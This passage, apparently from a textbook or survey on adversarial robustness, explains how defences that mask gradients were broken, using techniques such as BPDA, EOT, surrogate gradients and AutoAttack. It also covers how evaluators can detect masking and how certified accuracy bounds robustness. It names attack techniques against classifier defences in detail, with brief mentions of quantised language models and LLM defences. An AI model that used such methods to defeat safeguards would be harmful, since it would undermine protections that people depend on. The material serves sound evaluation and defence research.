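In the first two rows, the attack worked much better with gradients from an imperfect copy than with the model's own gradients. The opposite should be true, because an attacker who can read the weights has all the information the other attacker has and more. Most likely, training had made the model's own gradients less useful for attacks without correcting many of the model's errors.

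Papernot and colleagues conclude that training against small changes only masks gradients, while training against larger ones prevents the substitute attack. The second claim needs more evidence, because the 0.91% rate comes from the same one-step attack that the developer used in training. It doesn't show how well the model would resist an attack that takes hundreds of small steps.

Rounding can also mask gradients. If a program rounds a value to the nearest tenth, 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, and a small increase has no effect until the value crosses 0.55. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing LLMs in the Wild* that heavily quantised language models can appear to resist gradient attacks for this reason. An attacker can craft the input on a full-precision version of the model, which is often available to download if the model is open, and then use it against the quantised one.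 But if the developer rounds only the stored weights and the program still runs the input through ordinary arithmetic, the output can vary smoothly with the input and the gradient remains usable.

### What masking does achieve

Masking can work very well against an attacker who runs a standard program and doesn't investigate when it fails. The drop in success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% was real for the attack that the inventors of distillation used, and an attacker who relied on that program alone would have failed on almost every image.

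Masking can also make a difference against attackers with limited access. In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) studied four defences that hide gradients, two that try to classify altered images correctly and two that try to detect them. Two existing black-box attacks missed adversarial examples that the researchers' own method found. Their method adds random noise to the images, records the target model's scores for the noisy versions, and trains a substitute to reproduce those scores. Scores contain much more information than labels because they show when the model has become slightly less sure, even if its answer stays the same.

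These results suggest that the general rule about transferred examples is slightly too strong in practice. An attacker who sees only labels may fail to build a good enough substitute, so a company that masks its model's gradients and keeps its scores private may gain some protection. But Hashemi and colleagues conclude that testing such a defence only with black-box attacks gives its developer a false sense of security. Their attacker didn't need the weights or the training data. For the two defences that try to classify altered images correctly, the attacker also didn't need to know that a defence existed.

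An attacker who understands the defence can need very little extra work to get past it. Carlini and Wagner restored the gradients of a distilled network by dividing its scores by 100, which takes one line of code. Their stronger attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier ones that minimise the same kinds of distance, but none took more than a few minutes per image. They also published the code, so the next attacker could get past distillation with a standard program.

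## How defences built on masked gradients were broken

After defensive distillation failed, researchers began testing new defences against attacks that take many small steps, and several reported that their defences withstood them. Athalye and colleagues checked such claims in papers accepted at a leading conference, the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. They examined the nine defences that claimed to resist a white-box attacker but had no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team broke six of those completely and one partly.

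They distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradient:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the defence includes a step with no usable slope, such as rounding, or because the arithmetic becomes unstable.
- Stochastic gradients differ from one run to the next because the defence does something random.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients occur when the defence passes the image through a long chain of calculations. If each of 100 steps halves the gradient, only about 10⁻³⁰ of it is left. If each step makes it half as large again, it grows about 4 × 10¹⁷ times.

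### Replacing a step that has no slope

A program computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the model to get the error. The backward pass works back from the error to the image, multiplying by the slope of each step, so a single step with a slope of zero makes the whole gradient zero.

The answer to shattered gradients is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker leaves the forward pass alone but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth stand-in on the backward pass. If the defence g changes the image only slightly before the classifier f sees it, the stand-in can be a step that does nothing, which has a slope of 1:

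∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, computed at g(x)

Suppose an image has two brightness values, a and b, and the defence rounds both to the nearest tenth. The classifier computes 3a − 2b from the rounded values and answers "cat" if the result is above 0.1. For the image (0.46, 0.52), the rounding makes the true gradient zero. With the stand-in, the gradient is (3, −2), so the attacker should lower a and raise b. Steps of 0.02 give:

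| Step | Image | After rounding | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.46, 0.52) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | Cat |
| 1 | (0.44, 0.54) | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.2 | Cat |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.56) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.0 | Not cat |

The stand-in's gradient is approximate, so the attack may need more steps than usual, but the errors tend to average out. The forward pass has to use the real defence. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both passes, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and useless against another.

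Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. This defence needs a different stand-in, so the attackers used a version of the encoding in which each digit rises gradually with brightness.

### Averaging over the randomness

If a defence is random, a gradient from a single run may point the wrong way. Suppose the true slope for one pixel is 1 and the randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 5. One run gets the sign right only 58% of the time, but the average of 100 runs gets it right 98% of the time. Attackers therefore use Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over n random versions of the defence, t₁ to tₙ, at every step:

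gradient ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

One of the nine defences resized each image at random and then placed it at a random position within a black border, which allows about 12,500 combinations. Its inventors had tested an attack on a small fixed set of these and dismissed a larger attack as "computationally impossible". But an attacker needs only a fresh random sample of them at each step. EOT, which samples this way, reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

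The attackers needed only ten runs per step against stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off neurons. They also had to fix a numerical problem, because the defence divided by numbers very close to zero.

### Searching among images the defence leaves alone

Athalye and colleagues propose changing the variable when a defence runs a long chain of calculations. For example, a defence might move every point to the nearest point on a circle in hundreds of small steps. An attacker can describe each candidate point by its angle instead of its coordinates. Every candidate then already lies on the circle, so the defence does not move it, and the attacker needs only the gradient with respect to the angle.

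Defense-GAN similarly replaces a picture of a digit with the closest picture that an image generator can produce from any list of numbers, z. Athalye and colleagues searched over z and found adversarial examples among the generator's pictures. These examples needed changes less than 1.5 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave these pictures unchanged. The real one finds only an approximate match, and its errors altered the pictures enough to spoil the attack. The researchers then used BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time, and also used it against PixelDefend, the other defence with a long chain. In this study, the change of variable defeated only an idealised defence, while the other two techniques worked against real ones.

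### How much robustness remained

The table shows each defended model's accuracy under attack. The CIFAR-10 attacks could change each colour value by up to 0.031, or about eight brightness levels, except against cascade adversarial training, where the limit was 0.015.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy in the inventors' tests | Accuracy remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
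| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | Their adaptive attack never succeeded | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | One-step attacks only | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
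| Defense-GAN | Digits | Over 95% for the strongest version | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Claim upheld | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

Defense-GAN was the one defence that was only partly broken. Its inventors had attacked it by computing gradients through the whole search for a matching picture. Fewer than 5% of those attacks worked on the strongest version, even with no limit on changes to the picture.

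The detector is a special case because its inventors had presented it as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence. It measures how far an image lies from its neighbours inside the network. Athalye and colleagues fooled it without computing its gradient. They made adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, and in a test with a limit of 0.015, the detector passed 97% of them as normal. Its earlier success therefore came partly from weak test attacks, as well as from a poor gradient.

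### Why adversarial training held

Athalye and colleagues tested the version of adversarial training by Madry and colleagues, which chooses weights θ to minimise the average error on the worst image within the budget:

minimise over θ: average of max E(x + δ; θ), where no part of δ exceeds ε

In practice, the developer carries out the inner maximisation by attacking the current model with projected gradient descent, then trains on the results and repeats. Bending the gradient at a single point can mislead a one-step attack, but it helps much less against an attack that recomputes the gradient after every step. The method also adds no rounding, randomness or long chain of calculations, so the attacker gets a useful gradient but still often fails.

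At 47% accuracy, the model still wasn't safe, because the attacks fooled it on more than half of the images. Adversarial training was also hard to scale up to ImageNet, and it gave limited protection when the attacker measured the size of the change to an image differently. Eight years later, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training has continued to hold up in tests, but that it still scales poorly with model size, protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

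Combining adversarial training with a masking defence can make a model less robust than adversarial training alone. The thermometer model kept 30% accuracy under attack, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. Its inventors had trained it against their own attack on the encoded images, but that attack was too weak to find the worst cases. PixelDefend made no difference when Athalye and colleagues added it to an adversarially trained model.

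### Thirteen later defences

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them using only well-known techniques. The developers of twelve of the defences replied and confirmed the results.

Tramèr and colleagues group their results by attack method, not by why the original tests had failed. Their descriptions suggest that masking was the main problem in about four cases and a weak or badly aimed attack in about five. The other four are hard to classify because both problems seem to have contributed. The table shows seven of the thirteen defences on CIFAR-10.

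| Defence | Main problem with the original test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | Masking: sudden jumps in the output | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Masking: unstable arithmetic | 57% | Under 5% |
| Max-Mahalanobis training | Masking: very large gaps between scores | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| ME-Net | Masking: randomness | 35% | 15% |
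| Mixup inference | Both | About 57% | 43.9% |
| Ensemble diversity | Weak attack: too few steps | 48.4% | 0% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Badly aimed attack | 55% | 37% |

k-Winners-Take-All masks gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps only its largest signals and sets the rest to zero, so a minute change to the image can switch a different set of neurons on. The error stays nearly flat, jumps, and stays flat again, which makes the gradient at any one point useless. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image at each step to find the general slope.

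The defence based on error-correcting codes masked its gradients by accident. It takes an exponential and later a logarithm, which should cancel out, but rounding errors in between ruin the gradient. Removing these unnecessary operations and using a more stable measure of error was enough for an effective attack.

The ensemble diversity defence combines several models trained to disagree about the wrong answers. Nothing in its design should damage the gradient, but its inventors had stopped their main attacks after ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeating the attack and adding another that starts with a badly distorted image and moves towards the original reduced accuracy to zero.

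Asymmetrical adversarial training had sound gradients, but its inventors tested it with an attack that had the wrong goal. In one version, a classifier assigns the image to a class, and that class's detector decides whether to reject it. If the classifier has mislabelled a cat as a dog, the attacker only has to get past the dog detector. The inventors' attack could instead use its limited budget on getting past the truck detector. Targeting one class at a time reduced this version's accuracy from 30% to 11%. The version in the table, which has no separate classifier, kept 37% accuracy.

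Another defence compressed each image before classifying it, and its inventors had never attacked the two steps together. Every operation had a usable gradient, so a standard attack was enough. It changed 14.8 pixels in a typical digit image, about as many as for an undefended model.

A defence's results can therefore be inflated by an inadequate test even if it doesn't mask its gradients. The remedy also depends on the cause. Running the ensemble attack for longer exposed most of the problem, whereas a longer standard attack on k-Winners-Take-All still failed to make reliable progress. Researchers have found the same kind of overestimation when testing language model defences with adaptive attacks.

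### Purifying images with a diffusion model

Later defences reused the idea behind PixelDefend with better image generators. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds enough noise to an image to drown out an attacker's changes, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, and classifies the result.

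Choosing the amount of noise is difficult, as *NADD* (2026) illustrates with data clustered around 1 and −1. Too little noise leaves the attacker's change in place, but with too much, a value that started near 1 can end up near −1 when the model removes the noise, which in a real image could mean a different class.

DiffPure is also awkward to attack because it is random and has many steps, and computing its gradient in the usual way means storing every intermediate result. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that only five steps of a 2 GB purification model can take up to 25 GB of memory. DiffPure's inventors used the adjoint method, which recovers the intermediate results numerically, so memory use stays constant. They reported up to 5.44 percentage points more accuracy under attack than adversarial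 training on CIFAR-10. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives their accuracy under attack as 70.64%.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that errors in the adjoint calculation were spoiling the gradient. They replaced it with a surrogate that removes the same noise in fewer, larger steps, so that an ordinary gradient calculation fits in memory. This is still an approximation, but it worked much better. These are their results for the same defence under different attacks, all with a limit of 8/255, or about 0.031:

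| How the attacker got the gradient | Attack | DiffPure's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA with a step that does nothing | Strongest result reported | 81.45% |
| Adjoint method | Projected gradient descent with averaging | 74.38% |
| Surrogate | AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks | 63.60% |
| Surrogate | Projected gradient descent with averaging | 46.84% |

DiffPure's reported gain of up to 5.44 points over adversarially trained models suggests that those models had scored roughly 65%, so its corrected score is far below theirs. A similar purifier, GDMP, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%.

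BPDA did worst here, although it had defeated PixelDefend. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) offers an explanation. BPDA can reasonably treat blurring and JPEG compression as steps that do nothing, because they leave most of an image unchanged. That approximation is less accurate for a diffusion model, which redraws parts of an image even when the image hasn't been attacked.

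Other researchers also found that the original tests had been too easy. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points compared with earlier attacks. *ADBM* (2024) argues that even the surrogate is inadequate because it doesn't compute the full gradient, so 46.84% may still be too high.

Lee and Kim also proposed an improved purifier and tested it with the same attack that had exposed DiffPure. In a small test in *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) reduced that purifier's accuracy on ImageNet to about 20%, again with a limit of 8/255. Lee and Kim had reported 42.15%, but with half that limit, so a better attack can explain only part of the difference.

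Limits on computing power still restrict these tests in 2026. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), which purifies recordings before checking whether the speech is fake, uses BPDA with averaging because the full gradient takes too much computation. It leaves one competing purifier out of the adaptive test for the same reason. BPDA was the weakest attack on image purifiers in Lee and Kim's comparison, so the audio results may also be too favourable, though nobody can tell by how much without the stronger test.

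### A gradient no better than noise

Räber and colleagues mainly studied a form of purification that needs less computation, in which an image is compressed and then restored before classification. One such defence, Hyperprior, uses a neural network to compress images. Attacks using its gradient had almost no effect, and replacing that gradient with random numbers gave about the same result. After 400 attack steps with a limit of 4/255, accuracy was 78.92% with the real gradient and 79.22% with the random one.

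They then trained a second network to imitate Hyperprior and used the second network's gradient instead. The next table compares Hyperprior with JPEG and with CRDR, a compression network they set to generate realistic detail when restoring an image. Each attack took ten steps, again with a limit of 4/255.

| Source of the gradient | Hyperprior | JPEG | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.73% | 70.30% | 61.72% |
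| The classifier only, ignoring the defence | 48.76% | 65.68% | 59.80% |
| The defence itself | 78.84% | 8.72% | 35.88% |
| A step that does nothing | 10.94% | 18.70% | 56.36% |
| An imitation network | 0.98% | 5.19% | 47.62% |

Hyperprior's robustness came almost entirely from masking. CRDR differs because its own gradient gave the attacker the best results in this table. Räber and colleagues conclude that realistic detail makes a model harder to attack, and that masking doesn't explain the benefit.

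Their longer attacks support only a weaker version of that conclusion. The realistic setting of CRDR kept 36.10% accuracy after ten steps but 19.22% after 400, compared with 7.68% for the less realistic setting after 400. Realism still helps, but ten steps were too few to measure how much, and the realistic version was also more accurate before any attack. When the researchers added it to eleven of the best adversarially trained classifiers, all eleven became less accurate.

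### Do cost and limited access protect the defence?

Designing a good attack takes skill, and Tramèr and colleagues think nobody can automate it fully, so defenders can reply that few real attackers would make the effort. Running an attack is often easier than designing it. The attack on the idealised Defense-GAN took 50,000 steps but less than a minute per image. Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing an attack from one second to ten doesn't make a defence more robust. That holds for an attacker who needs one altered image, but the difference may matter to an attacker who needs thousands every hour.

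Heavy computation is also a problem for the defender. Räber and colleagues found that Lee and Kim's purifier takes over an hour to process 100 images on one graphics card, compared with 1.5 seconds for CRDR. A company would have to run the purifier on every customer's image, while an attacker spends computation only on the images they want to alter.

The other reply is that real attackers may not have the weights. All nine defences in the 2018 study were claimed to resist an attacker who had them, so this reply doesn't support those claims, but it may still matter to a company that keeps its model private. The evidence from transfer attacks is mixed. Examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained model reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained thermometer model to 67%, below the 80% that its inventors had reported for a white-box attack. In the table above, an attacker who used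 only the classifier's gradient and didn't know about the defence reduced accuracy by 30 points against Hyperprior but achieved little against JPEG or CRDR. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time.

Attackers who can query the defended model have better options. According to Tramèr and colleagues, attacks that use only the model's final label can match gradient attacks if run long enough. But randomness makes the standard versions of these attacks much less effective, and a service can limit queries. Finding the general slope of k-Winners-Take-All took 20,000 evaluations in each of 100 steps, or 2 million per image, which would be expensive and conspicuous through a paid interface.

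## How to tell real robustness from masked gradients

When gradients are masked, an attacker who can read the weights may do worse than one who can't, as happened with the digit classifiers trained on one-step examples. Most checks for masking are tests for contradictions like this. The evaluator should run the quick checks first, because a long attack that follows a broken gradient wastes computing time.

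### Checking the gradient itself

The evaluator starts by comparing the computed gradient with a slope measured directly. This means moving the input x a small distance η in some direction v, then the same distance the other way, and seeing how the error E changes:

measured slope = [E(x + ηv) − E(x − ηv)] / 2η

The measured slope should be close to v · ∇E, the slope the gradient predicts. For the spam filter in the first section, the gradient at x = 2 was −6. With η = 0.1, the errors at 2.1 and 1.9 are 0.49 and 1.69, so the measured slope is −1.2/0.2, or −6. If a program returned 0 or +6 as the gradient, its backward pass would have a fault. The measurement doesn't share that fault because it uses only the forward pass, which also produces the model's normal answers.

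The two slopes can agree even when the gradient is masked. Suppose the filter first rounds x to the nearest whole number. The gradient is then zero, and so is the slope measured with η = 0.1. With η = 0.6, the inputs 2.6 and 1.4 become 3 and 1, the errors are 4 and 16, and the measured slope is −10. An evaluator should therefore try several distances and count how often the gradient is exactly zero. If the defence is random, both measurements must use the same random choices, or the difference between them may be mostly noise.

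### More steps and larger changes

The next check compares a one-step attack with a many-step attack under the same limit on changes to the image. The many-step attack should do better, since it can improve on its first step. Athalye and colleagues explain that if the one-step attack succeeds on more images, the many-step attack has probably got stuck.

This check assumes that the attack is designed to reduce the same thing that the evaluator measures. *Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) tested an attack that lowers the total confidence of a program that detects objects in photos. A ten-step attack reduced the program's accuracy by 92.0%, while a stronger, 100-step attack reduced it by 89.4%. The stronger attack was still better at its task, because it removed 89% of the detections and the weaker one removed only 29%. Kang and Baek argue that the gradients were not masked, though they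 saw this pattern in only one of the four models they tested.

The evaluator then raises the limit on how much the attacker may change the image. A larger limit allows every change a smaller one does, so the success rate should rise or stay the same. With no limit, the attacker can turn a photo of a cat into a photo of a dog, so the attack should succeed on every image. If it doesn't, the attack is missing adversarial examples that exist.

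### Attacks that don't use the model's gradient

Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random changes to an image within the limit. If one of them fools the model after the gradient attack has failed, the gradient attack needs fixing. If none does, the evaluator has learned little, because random guessing is inefficient on images with thousands of numbers.

Query-only attacks and examples transferred from a substitute model are more demanding tests. A white-box attacker could use both methods, so a good gradient attack should succeed at least as often as they do.

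The evaluator should then design an adaptive attack, using the earlier results to decide how to fix the gradients. The attack should use a smooth approximation where the gradient is zero and averaging where it is unstable. These techniques broke the defences in the previous section. The attack must also take every part of the defence into account and try to cause what would count as a failure in real use.

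### An invented audit

Suppose an evaluator tests a defended classifier on 1,000 images and gets the results below. The figures are invented, and every attack except the unlimited one has the same limit.

| Test | Images still classified correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 940 | 94% |
| Gradient attack | 710 | 71% |
| Transferred examples | 380 | 38% |
| Query-only attack | 330 | 33% |
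| Gradient attack with no limit | 400 | 40% |

The 71% figure overstates the model's robustness because the gradient attack clearly misses some adversarial examples. Both attacks that don't use the model's gradient did much better than the one that does, and the unlimited attack failed on 40% of the images when it should have failed on none.

Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly whatever change the attacker makes within the limit. For all but 330 images, either the model was wrong to begin with or the query-only attack found a change that made it wrong. An attacker who has the weights could send the same queries, so robust accuracy against that attacker is also at most 33%.

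Robust accuracy may be lower still. If the transferred examples fool the model on 80 of the remaining 330 images, at most 250 are robust, or 25%. If the three limited attacks succeeded independently of one another on the 940 images, only about 100 would survive them all. The attacks usually overlap more than that, because some images are easier to attack than others. The evaluator needs the result for each image to know the overlap, since the three accuracy figures alone are consistent with anything from 0% to 33%.

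### Ballots that no one had defended

Masking can also occur in an ordinary model. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six models to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a US paper ballot. They chose common types of model, not ones from real voting machines. They imagined an attacker who had broken into a ballot printing company and could print bubbles that looked empty but that the scanner would count as votes. They also tested making filled bubbles count as empty.

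The table shows the accuracy of one model, ResNet-20, under the same attack with two different measures of error.

| Largest change to any pixel | Usual training error | Gap between the two scores |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255/255 (no limit) | 64.4% | 0% |

With the usual error, the model seemed to become more robust as the attacker gained more freedom to change the image, and it appeared to resist even an attacker who could replace the whole image.

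The gradient was zero because of limited numerical precision. For one image, the model gave the right answer a score of 49.2 and the wrong one −48.6. The probability of the wrong answer was about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, too small for 32-bit arithmetic to store at full precision, and the gradient calculation returned zero. A similar image had scores of 18.5 and −18.1, which made the probability about 10⁻¹⁶, and its gradient was not zero. Defensive distillation had hidden gradients in much the same way, but this model had become overconfident through ordinary training. Mahmood and colleagues avoided the problem by basing the attack on the difference between the scores before they are converted to probabilities.

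Masking doesn't mean that a model is fragile. The researchers trained another ResNet-20 only on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles. Under the usual attack it kept 100% accuracy even when there was no limit on the changes, which can't be right. The repaired attack reduced accuracy to zero with no limit and to 92.1% at 32/255, but still had no effect at 8/255. The masking was a sign that the first test was unreliable, but the researchers needed the repaired attack to measure how far off it was.

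The accuracy a model needs also depends on its use. Mahmood and colleagues describe a race with a two-point margin in which 12% of voters leave the contest blank. If every ballot carried an altered bubble and one in ten fooled the model, the loser could win, assuming that 30% of voters whose ballots then showed two votes submitted them anyway. A robust accuracy of 90% would therefore not be enough in that race. However, printing and scanning considerably weakened the attack for some models, so the results for digital images overstate the danger.

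### What AutoAttack adds

Evaluators need a standard test that doesn't depend on choosing the right settings for each model. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. An image counts as robust only if all four fail.

- APGD-CE is projected gradient descent on the usual training error, with a step size that adjusts itself. It begins with large steps and halves them when too few recent steps have raised the error or the best result has stopped improving. It then continues from the best image so far.
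- APGD-DLR uses the same search with a measure of error that doesn't depend on how large the scores are. AutoAttack aims it at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. It uses gradients of the scores and often works on models with masked gradients.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It sees the model's scores but uses no gradients, and sends up to 5,000 queries per image.

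The basic form of the error in APGD-DLR, the difference of logits ratio, is

DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so a model can't hide its gradients by having very large scores. The ballot models had only two classes and therefore no third score, so Mahmood and colleagues used just the top half of the fraction.

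Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random parts. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the inventors had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE but 0% under APGD-DLR, so an evaluator who used only APGD-CE would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

Their results for k-Winners-Take-All, which makes a model's output jump, resemble those of the invented audit. The defence's inventors had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. The best gradient attack reduced this to 32.34%, Square Attack to 20.44%, and all four attacks together to 18.50%. Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack reduced the accuracy of a version of the same defence to 0.16%. Square Attack had revealed the masking, but even the combined result greatly overstated the defence's robustness.

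### Where AutoAttack falls short

The standard version of AutoAttack isn't suited to random defences. In their version for these defences, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each step and evaluate each change in Square Attack over 20 runs of the model. They leave out FAB because it produces images so close to the boundary between two classes that a slight variation in the model can undo the attack. The evaluator has to know that the defence is random and choose this version.

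Defenses that detect adversarial examples are also hard to test, because an attack must both fool the classifier and evade the detector. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, note that automated attacks are hard to apply to such systems. Their attack, adapted to handle both goals, defeated four published detectors that had no known successful attack.

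When a defense uses input purification, an automated attack may target only the classifier and leave out the step that cleans the image. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) tested DiffPure, the diffusion-based purifier from the previous section, on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Accuracy fell from 67% when AutoAttack targeted only the classifier to 41% when the attack included the purifier and averaged over the randomness.

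Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. A poor score is good evidence that a defence is weak, but a defence that scores well still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack.

### Finding out why an attack failed

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) introduces six automatic warnings for diagnosing failed attacks, and suggests a repair for each. Running more attacks doesn't show an evaluator what went wrong with the earlier ones.

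| Problem | When the warning appears | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its calculation fails | Use a smooth stand-in |
| Unstable error | The error differs by an average of 10% or more at 100 points very close to the image | Average over many versions |
| Overlooked success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that isn't one | Keep the best image |
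| Unfinished search | The last ten steps produced at least 1% of the total improvement | Use more steps or change their size |
| Poor substitute | The image fools the substitute but not the real defence | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Stuck search | An attack with no limit fails | Change the measure of error |

The evaluator checks for the first two problems on a small sample, such as ten images, before running the attack. The next three checks use the attack's results. If the attack fails and none of these checks finds a problem, the evaluator reruns it with no limit on how much it can change the input. Pintor and colleagues found overlooked success even in the projected gradient descent attacks of the four most widely used Python libraries for this work.

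The warnings are useful because they suggest how to fix a flawed test. For example, the developers of a defence based on JPEG compression tested it by attacking the classifier without the compression step. In a reconstruction of that test, the defended model kept 74% accuracy, and the poor-substitute warning appeared for 78% of the images. When Pintor and colleagues used a stronger attack that included a smooth approximation of the compression, accuracy fell to 1%.

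They also tested six well-regarded defences with an unlimited attack. It failed on two to five of the ten images tested for five of the models, and on all ten for the sixth. Their conclusion that all these evaluations are unreliable is too strong, because an attack can get stuck far from the original image and still work well under a small limit. One of the ballot models, VGG-16, kept 45.3% accuracy against an unlimited attack that used the usual error. Under a limit of 16/255, that attack left 49.2% accuracy and the repaired attack left 49.5%, so masking had not inflated the result there. The failure of an unlimited attack is a good reason to look for a better attack, but it doesn't show that the reported accuracy is wrong.

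### Does DRIFT pass the checks?

Guesmi and Shafique's defence, DRIFT, puts four small filters in front of an existing classifier and uses them at random. Training pushes the filters' gradients to point in different directions, so the average gradient an attacker computes should be less useful. Guesmi and Shafique say this differs from masking because the gradients still exist and are accurate.

They support this with measurements on ViT-B/16, an image classifier. The median gradient length was 1.67, so the gradient had neither vanished nor exploded. They also compared computed and measured slopes in ten random directions for each image, at three distances. The median difference was between 0.005 and 0.008, which they take as evidence that the gradients are informative.

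Those differences are at least as large as the slope we would expect in a typical random direction. An image of the usual size for this classifier has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, and a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, so the typical slope should be about 1.67/√150,528, or 0.004. A program that always returned a gradient of zero would have done about as well in this comparison. Measuring the slope along the gradient itself, where it should be about 1.67, would be more informative.

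The attack results are mixed too. The table shows DRIFT's accuracy with ResNet-v2, another classifier, at a limit of 4/255.

| Attack | Accuracy remaining |
|---|---|
| VMI, a transfer attack that ignores the filters | 53.4% |
| Projected gradient descent with averaging | 53.8% |
| The same, with a stand-in for the filters | 60.2% |
| AutoAttack with averaging | 50.1% |

Knowing about the filters barely helped the attacker here, although it helped more on the other three classifiers. The stand-in weakened the attack, probably because it replaced a more accurate gradient. Guesmi and Shafique cite the 60.2% as an example of DRIFT's robustness, but their own AutoAttack result shows the true figure can't be above 50.1%.

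In their tests of the training method, accuracy under the averaging attack was 53.8% with the full method and 3.7% without the parts that push the gradients apart. Those parts reward the filters for having different gradients, not for classifying altered images correctly, so some of the improvement may come from making the attacker's search harder rather than from real robustness. Longer attacks with more averaging, and query-only attacks on the whole defended system, would help to settle this.

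A defence that passes every check could still be weak. Athalye and colleagues warn that their signs of masking may not cover every case, and Pintor and colleagues compare their own warnings to software tests, which find known kinds of fault but can't show that a program has none. Checks for masking might also have missed the badly aimed attack on asymmetrical adversarial training. A single successful attack disproves a claim of robustness, so a defender would have to rule out every attack to prove one.

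### Guarantees and the best available scores

For some models, a mathematical proof can show that no change within a stated limit will alter the model's answer for a particular image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that have both a correct answer and such a proof. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks provide an upper bound.

A model's measured accuracy under attack can be very close to its proven minimum. Croce and Hein tested a classifier of handwritten digits, allowing attacks to change each pixel by at most 0.3. Its developers had proved that no attack within this limit could reduce its accuracy below 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 93.96%. On the standard set of 10,000 test digits, that leaves only 64 in doubt.

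Guarantees for larger images are much weaker. Guesmi and Shafique list certified results for an ImageNet classifier protected by randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image. Certified accuracy was 56% for changes up to a straight-line distance of 0.5, 45% for a distance of 1 and 20% for a distance of 3. A distance of 3, spread evenly over the image's 150,528 numbers, changes each one by less than 0.008, or about two of the 255 brightness levels. An attacker who may change every number by four levels can move the image a distance of about 6, which is beyond all of these guarantees. The guarantees also don't cover rotating the picture or putting a sticker on the object if the resulting change is larger than the certified distance.

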